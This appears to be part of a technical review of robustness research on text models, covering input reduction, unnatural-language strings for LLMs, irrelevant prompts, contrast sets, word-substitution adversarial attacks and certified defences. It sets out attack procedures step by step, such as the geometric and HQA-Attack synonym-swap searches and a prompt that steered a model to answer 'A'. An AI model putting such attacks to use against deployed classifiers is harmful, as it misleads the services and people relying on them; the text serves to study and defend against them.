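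Their next experiment is more informative. They trained ten BERT models on SQuAD with different random seeds, which change the starting values of some weights and the order of the training examples. Then they compared the reduced questions from five pairs of models. If Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the numbers of times that word i occurs in two fragments, the overlap is

J = Σ min(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) / Σ max(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)

"Where practice Super" and "did practice Super" share two of four distinct words, so their overlap is 50%. The average overlap for the reduced questions was 57.1%, compared with 13.8% for random fragments of the same length. The two questions were identical in 33.6% of pairs, compared with 0.9% of random pairs. The choice of words is therefore not specific to one training run. Overlap between networks with different designs was lower, at 26% to 32%, but still about twice what chance would produce.

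Agreement alone doesn't show that the words help. To test whether they do, Longpre and colleagues used a BERT model trained on one dataset to reduce that dataset's questions, then gave the reduced questions to BERT models trained on the other datasets. The table shows F1 scores on SQuAD questions, with the paper's human scores in the last row. The last column shows the gain from random fragments to reduced questions, divided by the gain from random fragments to full questions.

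| Who answered | Full question | Reduced question | Random fragment | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on NewsQA | 78.2 | 61.3 | 22.8 | 70% |
| BERT trained on Natural Questions | 75.3 | 55.2 | 23.3 | 61% |
| BERT trained on HotpotQA | 71.5 | 49.5 | 21.1 | 56% |
| BERT trained on TriviaQA | 54.6 | 34.3 | 15.2 | 48% |
| BERT trained on SearchQA | 40.3 | 24.8 | 11.9 | 46% |
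| People | 91.2 | 41.6 | 26.5 | 23% |

Across all 30 dataset pairings, the reduced questions closed 46.6% of the gap on average, ranging from 23% to 81%. The words left after reduction are clearly more useful to these models than random words. They are also more useful to people, although the human figures are rough and come from only 100 questions.

People can easily recognize some of this information. In the paper's opening example, BERT still answers "Classic" when the question "What's the name of the United Kingdom's sole remaining news cinema?" is reduced to "news". The accompanying paragraph describes the Classic as the country's "last surviving news cinema", so a reader asked to pick a phrase about "news" could plausibly find it, although Longpre and colleagues call the one-word question nonsensical for humans. The most common words in the reduced SQuAD questions include "who" and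 "when", from which anyone can infer that the answer is a person or a date.

The models still gained more from the fragments than people did. They may pick up signals people miss, but the way the fragments were chosen could also explain the difference. Input reduction searches for a fragment on which one BERT model keeps its answer, and that answer is usually right. Another BERT model starts from the same pre-trained weights and may respond to odd inputs in the same way, so it would tend to repeat the answer whether or not the words support it. Random fragments have no such advantage because they weren't chosen for their effect on a model. A cleaner test would reduce the questions with one kind of network and answer them with another.

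The transfer results also show that a model is mistaken when it becomes more confident after a question is reduced. In all 30 pairings, models that had no part in the reduction scored lower on the reduced questions than on the full ones, so the removed words carried information. The remaining fragments can still be informative even when the model's confidence is too high.

### The empty questions

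Longpre and colleagues mention that the most common reduced question on SQuAD is the empty string. In 40% of cases, the program could delete the entire question without changing the answer.

An empty string can't hold a hidden signal, so the model's answer must come from the paragraph and what the model has learned about the phrases that questions usually ask for. If a paragraph contains one prominent date and SQuAD questions often ask for dates, the date is a good guess even without a question. That guess uses real information about the answer, which comes from the paragraph and the habits of the people who wrote the questions.

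The 40% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. BERT's F1 score on full SQuAD questions was 87.7, and its answers to the reduced questions are the same by design. If 40% of the reduced questions were empty, the random fragments of matching length would be empty too, and those cases alone should add about 35 points (0.40 × 87.7) to the score on random fragments, which was only 26.4. Two sets of random fragments should also have matched far more than 0.9% of the time, because all empty strings are identical. Longpre and colleagues probably left the empty questions out of these comparisons or counted them on a different set of examples. If they left them out, the overlap and transfer results describe only the questions from which the model needed at least one word.

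The empty questions also weaken the argument that bias in the training data isn't the explanation. Longpre and colleagues reason that such a bias would be specific to one dataset, so fragments that work across datasets must reflect something more general. But the six datasets are similar. All were available in a format where every question is answered by a span of the passage. Three use Wikipedia passages, and three have questions written by crowd workers. A model trained on any of them could learn similar tendencies in choosing spans, and these would transfer to the others.

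The overlaps fit this view at least as well. When BERT models trained on SQuAD and on NewsQA both reduced NewsQA questions, their fragments overlapped by 41.0%, compared with 21.6% for random fragments. The corresponding figures for SearchQA, which pairs clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with web snippets, were 11.9% and 9.6%. In the same comparison with XLNet, the overlap was 22.7%, below the 26.3% for random fragments. So agreement beyond chance nearly or completely disappears when the datasets differ enough.

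Longpre and colleagues conclude only that the fragments may relate "at least in part, to useful and transferable signals". They also found that penalizing confidence on reduced questions slightly lowered average accuracy on other datasets. They compare their results to a well-known claim about images, which is based on a much more direct experiment.

### Predictive patterns in images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that image classifiers are easy to fool because they rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that people can't see. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

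E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it stays correlated when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose an attacker can shift any feature by 0.3. A feature whose correlation with the correct label is 0.8 still has a correlation of 0.5 after the attack, but one that starts at 0.2 falls to −0.1 and points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call the second feature useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features because it measures only how well they predict the labels of unaltered pictures.

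To test whether such features exist, they built a training set that looks mislabelled to people:

1. Take a picture, say of a dog, and choose another class at random, say "cat".
2. Change the pixels slightly until a standard network labels the picture "cat". A person still sees a dog.
3. Store the altered picture with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network only on pictures altered this way, then test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

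The new network classified the ordinary pictures with good accuracy. Nothing visible to a person linked the training pictures to their labels, so the network must have learned from the small alterations. These must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats. This also explains why an adversarial picture made for one network often fools another, since both have probably learned the same patterns.

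The claim doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Nakkiran, constructed some that contain no such features. These can still fairly be called "bugs", since a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary pictures.

The later paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) disputes how real the features are, and concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from pictures, trained networks on them in several ways, and divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same training method reached on the original pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ratio was 0.645 for networks that learned from labels, but 0.141 for a diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from pictures and doesn't need labels. For robust features,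 the ratios were 0.880 and 0.861.

Their standard is demanding, since a pattern that predicts labels is useful to a classifier even if a diffusion model can't learn much from it. But the result does show that a claim about usefulness needs to specify the task and the training method. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes a middle position, arguing that some non-robust features look meaningless but are entangled with patterns people recognize, while others are independent artifacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the more philosophical question of whether people would use these features in their own categories if they could perceive them.

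### What carries over to text

The definitions above depend on changes too small for people to notice, which are not possible in text. Input reduction deletes most of a question, so a reduced question is not an adversarial example in the sense that Ilyas and colleagues studied, and their result doesn't directly explain it.

The broader idea has a counterpart in the universal triggers, where a word's pointwise mutual information with a label plays much the same role as ρ does for an image feature. Here, though, everyone can read the word and misses only the statistic. People who haven't counted words in SNLI can't know how strongly "nobody" is associated with contradiction, and even if they knew, they would have little reason to rely on it outside SNLI.

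The retraining experiment carries over more easily, since researchers can train a model on strange texts and test it on ordinary ones. Longpre and colleagues instead trained on full questions and tested on fragments, a design that can't distinguish information in the fragments from habits the models share. Gupta and colleagues came closer by training RoBERTa on shuffled sentences, but they changed only the word order, so a person could still read every word.

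### Unreadable text that encodes a readable one

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, applied the idea to large language models. They searched for strings that look like noise but that a model can translate back into a given English text S. The search looks for the string x that maximizes

Σ_M Σ_t log P_M(S | x, t)

Here P_M(S | x, t) is the probability that model M outputs S given x and an instruction t, such as a request to translate x into natural language. The sums run over several instructions and two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, with about seven billion parameters each.

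1. The program shuffles the words of S and inserts exclamation marks at random.
2. For each model, it uses the gradient to list the most promising replacement tokens at every position, much as HotFlip does.
3. It creates a batch of candidates, each with one token replaced by a random choice from these lists.
4. It scores every candidate on both models, keeps the best one and returns to step 2.

One original reads "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The search turned it into a string that includes "algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly. seastar", along with pieces of German and program code.

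Duan and colleagues then gave models such strings followed by a question in plain English. One set of 100 texts contained facts about invented companies, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and another contained 100 easy school mathematics problems. The control was the string the search started from, which had shuffled words and inserted characters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models not used in the search.

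| Model | Facts: original | Facts: shuffled | Facts: searched | Maths: original | Maths: shuffled | Maths: searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama-3-70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |

The mathematics results are the better test, because many of the factual questions only require the model to find a name. To work out the total number of arms in Carly's collection, a model has to match each number to the right animal. Seven starfish with 5 arms each and one animal with 14 arms give the correct total of 49, while 14 starfish with 5 arms each and one animal with 7 would give 77. Shuffling removes the correct pairing, and the search partly restores it in a form that models outside the search can also use.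 In this respect, the strings carry information that a person would struggle to extract. In Carly's string, for example, "14" stands right next to "starfish", which suggests the wrong pairing.

But most of the original words are still in the strings, and Duan and colleagues found that models rely on them. They deleted tokens one at a time and measured how much the network's final vector changed. Deleting a token from the original text usually changed it more than deleting added noise. When they barred the search from using the original words, performance became much worse. The paper has no human scores, so we don't know how much of the content a patient reader could recover.

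In a second control, Duan and colleagues kept only the most important 30%, 50% or 70% of tokens in the mathematics problems. Llama-3-70B then answered at most 24% correctly, compared with 75% for the searched strings. This control is less convincing than it looks, because the 70% version of Carly's problem omits the number 14 and so cannot be solved. Low scores on such texts reflect missing facts more than the model's need for the searched form.

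They also ran a version of the retraining experiment. They replaced each instruction in about 1,000 instruction-answer pairs with a string found by search, left the answers in English, and trained three models on the result. A GPT-4o judge preferred these models' responses to those of models trained on the original instructions 49.7% of the time on average, where 50% means equal quality.

The other controls show how much of this depends on the instructions. On a collection of standard benchmarks, Llama-3-70B scored 76.0% after training on the original instructions and 74.8% with the searched strings, but only 63.1% with empty instructions and 62.7% with random tokens. The gap was small for Gemma-2-9B, which scored 60.5% with either the original or the searched instructions and 58.2% with empty ones. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B did slightly better with empty instructions than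 with the originals. A model can learn a good deal about how to respond from the answers alone, so equal quality is only limited evidence that the searched strings contributed usable information. The Llama-3-70B results are the strongest evidence that they did.

Despite the similar title, this falls short of what Ilyas and colleagues did, which was to remove everything a person could use to justify the labels. Duan and colleagues built each string to encode a specific English text and left most of that text's words in place, so their strings are closer to a noisy code than to a hidden pattern in the data. The strings are also not evidence about "did" or "Where did practice Super?", because input reduction adds nothing to make up for the words it deletes.

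### Readable prompts about something else

A text can also be readable but have no apparent connection to the task. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) looked for instructions of this kind that improve a model's answers. The model still sees the full question after the irrelevant prompt.

Their search needs only the target model's answers. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, is instructed to write 24 candidate prompts that avoid the subject of the test, and a filter rejects any that contain forbidden words, such as "equation" or "calculate" for mathematics. The search measures the target model's accuracy with each prompt and keeps the best five, from which Qwen writes 24 new ones. After three rounds, it selects the prompt that performs best on separate validation questions. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks. The "best ordinary prompt" is the one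 with the highest average among seven general-purpose prompts, such as a request to think step by step. PromptWizard is a program that optimizes relevant prompts for each benchmark.

| Target model | Best ordinary prompt | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompt for each benchmark | One irrelevant prompt for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 | 34.3 |
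| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 73.3 |

For the two smallest models, irrelevant prompts did no better than the best ordinary prompt. For OLMo, they beat the ordinary prompts, but they had the advantage of being tuned to each benchmark. PromptWizard's prompts, which were also tuned this way, did about as well. Only Qwen3.5-27B did clearly better with irrelevant prompts than with both ordinary prompts and PromptWizard's.

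Many of the winning prompts are also more relevant to the task than their vocabulary suggests. The one for Qwen3.5-27B on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, describes a sorter of tiles, of which "only one fits the empty slot", and ends with an instruction to give the letter of the fitted tile. This is an ordinary multiple-choice instruction in the form of an analogy. The single prompt that worked across all benchmarks for the same model is an instruction to apply a "strict output filter" that removes introductions and explanations, which amounts to a request for a short answer.

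Batorski and colleagues justify calling the prompts "spurious" by comparing their vector representations with those of the task descriptions. The similarity was about as low as for random unrelated text. But that comparison mostly measures shared subject matter, and an analogy can give a clear instruction without mentioning the task's subject.

The same applies to prompts that push a model towards particular answers. One of them made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A on 99.7% of the GPQA questions, more often than the direct command to pick the first answer (92.2%). The prompt tells the model that it guards a cave where only the first breath is visible, and that when it sees a sequence of options, "the first one is the only presence felt". Any reader would understand this as a hint to choose the first option.

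Batorski and colleagues had the generator write prompts made mostly of strings such as "b9#yk-w3", with a few plain words telling the model to pick one letter and stop. On GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with these gibberish prompts, 54.4% with readable but irrelevant prompts and 41.1% with the best ordinary prompt. The imagery in the readable prompts therefore contributed little to accuracy on this test, and the short format instructions may have been enough. Steering the model towards option A, however, required a metaphor it could interpret, and gibberish reached only 56.7%.

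The format may matter so much because the experiment limited each answer to 256 tokens. A model encouraged to reason at length may reach this limit before it states its answer, while a model told to use few words does not. The scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fit this explanation. Qwen3.5-27B scored between 47.3% and 83.1% with the ordinary prompts, and 92.0% with an irrelevant prompt that includes "Keep your words minimal". Batorski and colleagues would have to repeat the test with a higher limit to find out how much of the gain remains.

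The prompts for MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, are hard to explain by analogy or brevity. The winning prompt for Qwen3.5-27B is an instruction to act as a scribe in a candlelit room and describe the scratch of the quill and the smell of the ink. The model scored 46.0% with this prompt, compared with 34.0% with the best ordinary prompt and 33.3% with PromptWizard. The test had only about 100 problems, so the advantage was about a dozen correct answers, but this is the paper's best example of an irrelevant text that helps. The prompts also transferred poorly between models. OLMo scored 89.7% on GSM8K with one prompt, but Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 37.8% with the same prompt and 53.2% with its own irrelevant prompt. If these prompts contain a useful signal, much of it works only for the model that guided the search.

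## Locating the boundary around a text

When two similar texts get different labels, the model's decision boundary runs somewhere between them. That doesn't show whether the boundary is in the right place, or whether a smaller edit would also have crossed it. Researchers check the boundary's position by comparing the model's labels with the correct ones on several texts close to a test item. They measure its distance from the item by searching for smaller and smaller edits that change the label, or by proving that no edit in a stated set can change it.

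### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner and colleagues (2020) rewrote test items by hand in ways that usually changed the correct answer. The rewritten versions of an item form its contrast set.

Their definition starts from a distance d and a limit ε. The local decision boundary around a text x is

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

This collection contains every text x′ closer to x than ε, together with its correct label y′. It describes a boundary by the labels on either side, so it also works for text, where there is no continuous surface to describe. A contrast set is a sample from the collection. Gardner and colleagues let experts, usually the people who had built the dataset, judge which versions were similar enough, rather than choosing a formula for the distance d.

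1. They listed the abilities that the dataset was meant to test.
2. They drew original items from its test set.
3. They changed each item slightly, aiming at one of the listed abilities, so that the correct answer usually changed too.
4. They recorded the new correct answer.

Writing the edited examples took one to three minutes each for most datasets. Gardner and colleagues advise against consulting a model while writing, because the set would then reflect that model's particular weaknesses. They also doubt that a program could do the work, since it would have to determine the correct answer before and after each edit, which requires already being able to do the task.

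Each edit in a contrast set changes the correct label, and the experimenter checks whether the model's label changes too. If it doesn't, the model is undersensitive. This is nearly the opposite of an adversarial edit, which changes the model's label but not the correct one.

The main score is consistency, the percentage of sets in which the model answers the original and all its variants correctly. The table shows six of the ten datasets. The first two score columns give F1 for DROP, the percentage of phrases attached to the right word for the parsing data, and accuracy for the rest.

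| Dataset and task | Variants per set | Original items | Variants | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB: is a film review positive or negative? | 1.0 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does an argument support a claim? | 1.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two pictures? | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
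| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| English parsing: which word does a phrase belong to? | 1.0 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

If BERT had never misclassified both IMDB reviews in a pair, it would have gotten both right in 93.8 + 84.2 − 100 = 78.0% of pairs, almost exactly the consistency that Gardner and colleagues measured. Nearly all its failures were therefore pairs with one right answer and one wrong one. If the two reviews in each pair have opposite correct labels, BERT gave both reviews in these pairs the same label. In about 22% of pairs, the experts' edits moved the review across the correct boundary but not across BERT's.

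The parser has the same problem more severely. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase attaches to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it attaches to "demanded". The same calculation shows that the parser got exactly one sentence right in about 76% of pairs, which, with two plausible attachments, means it chose the same one both times. Gardner and colleagues suggest that it had learned which of the two words "with" usually attaches to and ignored the rest of the phrase.

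Consistency scores are hard to compare between datasets because a model has more chances to fail on larger sets. On NLVR2, a model with the same two accuracies but independent errors would have a consistency of about 27%, so the actual 30.1% tells us little beyond the two accuracies. On BoolQ, the same calculation gives about 17%, far below the actual 59.0%, which suggests that RoBERTa's errors were concentrated in a minority of the sets.

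To check whether the variants were harder than the originals, members of the team answered at least 100 items from each of four datasets, before and after the change, leaving out items they had written themselves. Their accuracy on IMDB film reviews fell from 94.3% to 93.9%. On Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset about who or what a phrase refers to, their score fell by 6.8 points, while the model's fell by 15.1. Greater difficulty could explain a good part of the model's drop on Quoref, but almost none of its drop on IMDB.

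A failure on a contrast set proves that the model's boundary differs from the correct one near that item, but a success is weaker evidence that the two match, because the set samples only a handful of the nearby texts. Gardner and colleagues therefore say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. The method also locates the model's boundary imprecisely. In one review, "The premise is promising, gags are copious" became "The premise is perfect, gags are hilarious", and other clauses changed too. If a model labels both versions correctly, its boundary could lie anywhere between them.

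### Searching towards the boundary

A search can measure the distance to the boundary more precisely. *DeepFool*, a method for images, looks for the closest point on the boundary, but in text that point rarely corresponds to a sentence. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) used the point to set the direction of their attack. The attack needs white-box access, and they tested it on convolutional and recurrent networks.

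1. The program replaces each word in turn with a placeholder whose embedding is all zeros, and picks the word whose loss lowers the probability of the correct label most.
2. It computes the vector v for the whole text and uses DeepFool to find b, the nearest point on the boundary in the space of these vectors. The arrow r = b − v is the shortest route there.
3. It puts each dictionary synonym of the chosen word into the text and computes the new vector, v_m.
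4. It calculates how far each synonym moves the text along the route, z_m = (v_m − v) · r / ‖r‖, where ‖r‖ is the length of the arrow.
5. It keeps the synonym with the largest z_m, or the original word if every synonym moves the text away from the boundary. It then returns to step 1 with the remaining words, and stops when the label changes or no words are left.

In one example, a recurrent network correctly labelled a review of a dinosaur film as negative, and the attack then made three swaps. A distance below zero means the text has crossed the boundary. The last column, calculated from the probability, is the negative label's score minus the positive label's.

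| Swap | Distance to the boundary | Probability of "negative" | Lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 84.2% | 1.67 |
| boredom → ennui | 0.56 | 76.6% | 1.18 |
| save → preserve | 0.25 | 62.6% | 0.52 |
| unfortunately → regrettably | −0.14 | 42.9% | −0.28 |

The lead is about 2.1 times the distance in every row, apart from rounding. This is what one would expect from a flat boundary between two labels, where the distance from v is the lead in score divided by the length of w₁ − w₂, the difference between the two labels' weight vectors. For a model with two labels and a linear last layer, the distance therefore adds nothing to what the confidence already shows. (One printed distance for another film review, −1.89, doesn't fit its probability of 40.2%, and is probably a misplaced decimal point for −0.19.)

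This distance also doesn't predict how many words have to change, because changing one word can move the text's vector a long way or hardly at all. Another film review started at a distance of 2.45, three times as far as the dinosaur review, yet replacing "tedious" with "wordy" was enough to flip its classification.

On IMDB, the geometric attack flipped 99.1% of the recurrent network's correct labels by changing 3.0% of the words on average. PWWS, an older attack that chooses swaps by their effect on the correct label's probability, flipped 84.1% by changing 3.8%. On AG's News, both attacks succeeded about 86% of the time against the convolutional network, but the geometric one changed 16.3% of the words and PWWS only 10.0%, so heading for the nearest point on the boundary doesn't always lead to a smaller edit. People labelled 90% of the original news items correctly but only 81% of the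 altered ones, so some of those edits had probably damaged the meaning.

Commercial services often return only a label. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, showed that a genetic search can work with nothing else. *TextHacker* (2022) writes the goal of such a search as a minimization:

minimize d(x′, x) over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x)

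Here f gives the model's label, and d is the proportion of changed words. The search cannot tell whether an edit that leaves the label unchanged has brought the text any closer to the boundary. It gets around this by starting on the far side and working back towards the original. The method of Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, has these steps:

1. Replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the label changes.
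2. Put back the original word that makes the text most similar to the original without restoring the original label. Repeat until no further word can go back.
3. For each word that is still different, try five random synonyms and keep the one that makes the text most similar to the original, as long as the label stays wrong.
4. Sample five synonyms of that word to estimate the direction in embedding space in which similarity rises, and move to the synonym that lies most nearly in that direction and keeps the label wrong.
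5. Return to step 2, and stop when the budget of queries runs out.

At the end of step 2, restoring any one of the changed words would bring back the original label, so the program has found two texts that differ by one word and lie on opposite sides of the boundary. Liu and colleagues report the percentage of words changed in their attack on a convolutional network. In the middle column, the program puts original words back but chooses synonyms at random.

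| Dataset | Random start | Original words put back | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 39.2% | 11.7% | 11.2% |
| AG's News | 43.5% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Yelp | 38.6% | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| IMDB | 31.0% | 3.9% | 3.3% |

Most of the reduction comes from restoring words, which needs no gradient or confidence score. Against BERT, with at most 1,000 queries per text, the full method changed 11.1% of the words on MR and 3.6% on IMDB. TextFooler changed 16.7% and 6.1%, even though it had access to the model's confidence scores. TextFooler never checks whether its earlier swaps were necessary.

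But the two sets of figures come from different rules. Liu and colleagues' search prefers similar texts but doesn't require a minimum similarity, and the texts it found on MR had an average similarity of only 0.74, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder. Ten volunteers labelled 50 such texts with 87.4% accuracy. The paper reports no accuracy for the original texts, so we can't tell how many of the errors the edits caused.

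Suppose D is the smallest number of word swaps, from a fixed list of substitutes, that changes a text's label. If a search changes the label with k swaps, then D ≤ k. But k can be far larger than D, even when every swap the search made is necessary. For example, undoing any one of three swaps may restore the original label, even though a single swap elsewhere in the text would have been enough to change it.

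### Proving that the label cannot change

A certificate gives a limit from the other side, by proving that no edit in a stated set changes the label. Take a text with three positions, each of which allows four substitutes as well as the original word. There are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible texts. Suppose that the model adds up one contribution per position and labels the text positive if the total is above zero. The original scores 1.0, and the worst substitutes at the three positions lower the score by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. The lowest possible score is then

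1.0 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.1

All 125 texts are positive, and the effects of just 12 substitutes are enough to prove it. If the last position could lower the score by 0.3 instead of 0.1, the minimum score would be −0.1, and the text with the worst substitute in every position would flip the label. The bound is exact here because each word's effect doesn't depend on the other words.

Neural networks do not add up words independently, so the calculation has to follow the possible values through every layer. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, did this with interval bound propagation, a method from image recognition. (*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same method to swaps of characters and synonyms.)

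1. For each position, the program finds the smallest and largest value of every number in the embedding, over all the allowed words. These limits form a box that contains all the embeddings.
2. For each unit in the next layer, it computes the smallest and largest output that inputs inside the box could produce.
3. It repeats this layer by layer until it has limits on the final scores.
4. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, no combination of allowed words can change the answer.

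Each word could be replaced with up to eight near-synonyms, and a language model removed those that didn't suit the sentence. Even so, the median film review had 10^31 possible versions. No search could test them all, but the program computed certificates for 1,000 reviews in five seconds, while a genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

The limits are safe but can be much too wide. Suppose a position allows two words with the embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a unit subtracts the second number from the first. Its output is 0 for both words. But the box lets each number vary separately between 0 and 1, even though the two always rise together. It therefore includes (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the interval for the output runs from −1 to 1.

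This error can multiply with depth. Suppose every layer of a network turns its two inputs a and b into a − b and a + b. Each layer doubles the width of the intervals, because either output could combine the extremes of both inputs, so ten layers make them 1,024 times as wide. But two consecutive layers produce −2b and 2a, so the true ranges only double every two layers and grow by a factor of 32 over ten. The bound is then 32 times as wide as the true range, and each further pair of layers doubles that factor. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds gave no usable result on BERT for this reason.

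Jia and colleagues dealt with the problem by training networks to have tight bounds. For each training text they minimized

(1 − κ) · L + κ · L_max

where L is the ordinary loss, L_max is the interval bound on the worst loss that any allowed substitution could cause, and κ sets the balance between them. They also let the network adjust its word embeddings so that near-synonyms fit into smaller boxes. Without this adjustment, certified accuracy did not get above 52.2% in their preliminary tests.

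The table gives results on IMDB. The first column is accuracy after a genetic attack like the one from 2018, and the second is the percentage of reviews with a correct label and a certificate. The percentage that keep a correct label under every allowed substitution must lie between the two.

| Network and training | After the attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
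| Convolutional, with randomly altered texts added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Convolutional, with interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Recurrent, with interval bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The true figure is known to within a point for the convolutional network trained with interval bounds, but it could be almost anything from 0.3% to 35.2% for the one trained on randomly altered texts. Interval bounds are therefore of little use for examining a network trained in the ordinary way. The training that makes them useful produces a different network, with a different boundary and lower accuracy on unaltered reviews (81% compared with 89%).

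When the attack did flip one of this other network's correct labels, the network's confidence had usually been low from the start, exceeding 70% in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the ordinary network. The other network's errors also nearly always came from changing a couple of words rather than many. High confidence is a poor guide to distance from the boundary in an ordinary model, but the link between them evidently depends on how a model is trained.

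Jia and colleagues found that if a model treated all near-synonyms as the same word, chains of near-synonyms would merge 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary into one group, which would include "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Certificates since 2019

Recent work on interval-style bounds still concerns small networks. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, derive bounds for two kinds, convolutional networks and LSTMs. If a substitution shifts the input numbers by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, they show that an output F changes by at most

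Σⱼ Mⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

M limits the slope of the output, and T limits how fast that slope changes. Training keeps both M and T small. In the reported results, 90.7% of texts in a Yahoo dataset were certified and correctly labelled, about 23 percentage points more than with an earlier method that limits only the slope.

M already limits the slope at every point in the region, so the first sum alone is a valid bound, and adding T can only widen it. Any tightening of the certificates must therefore come from training, which apparently produces networks with gentler slopes when it also penalizes curvature. Bouri and colleagues also criticize many certified defences for assuming that the defender knows the attacker's list of synonyms; a certificate for one list doesn't cover words that aren't on it.

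For larger models, researchers mostly certify a modified classifier by randomized smoothing. The modified classifier makes many randomly altered copies of a text, has the original model label each one, and returns the most frequent label. This method needs only the model's outputs, so it works regardless of the model's depth. *AdaptDel* (2025) alters the copies by deleting words, and obtains guarantees that cover deletions, insertions and substitutions. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models and counts how many tokens an attacker may change without changing the label.

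The argument for deletion is short. Suppose an attacker makes r edits, and the program deletes each word with probability q. With probability q^r, a copy has lost every place where the original and the edited text differ, and then it can't show which of the two it came from. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), a paper on cheaper substitutes for such certificates, gives the resulting limit. If a proportion p of the original's copies receive the label, the proportion for the edited text is at least

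p − 1 + q^r

With two labels, the answer is safe as long as this value stays above one half. For p = 0.95 and q = 0.9, it is 0.54 after five edits and 0.48 after six, so the certificate covers any five edits. However, the model receives only a tenth of the words, or about two from a 20-word review, which is the length of the fragments that input reduction leaves. In practice, the program must estimate p from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

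*CluCERT* defines its certified radius as the number of changed tokens, which is a simple measure of distance but ignores meaning. One substitution turns "I would recommend this hotel to anyone" into "I would recommend this hotel to nobody". If a model labels the first sentence positive with a certified radius of one, it is certain to label the second positive too, which is wrong. A larger radius is better only if every edit within it leaves the correct label unchanged. Jia and colleagues' lists of near-synonyms mostly meet that condition, but a limit of five arbitrary edits doesn't.

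When a certificate and a search use the same set of edits, they give lower and upper bounds on the distance D to the boundary. If the certificate rules out any label change within r swaps and the search finds one with k, then r < D ≤ k. For example, if the certificate covers two swaps and the search succeeds with five, the distance is three, four or five. If the sets of edits differ, the two numbers can't be combined this way.

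### Drawing the boundary

Both methods deal with one text at a time. A plot can show the boundary over a whole region if the inputs have only two dimensions. In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) prompted language models with pairs of numbers, each given one of two labels. The correct boundary was a straight line, a circle, or the gap between two interlocking crescents. They then asked for the label of every point on a 50-by-50 grid, which took 2,500 queries per plot, and coloured the grid by the answers.

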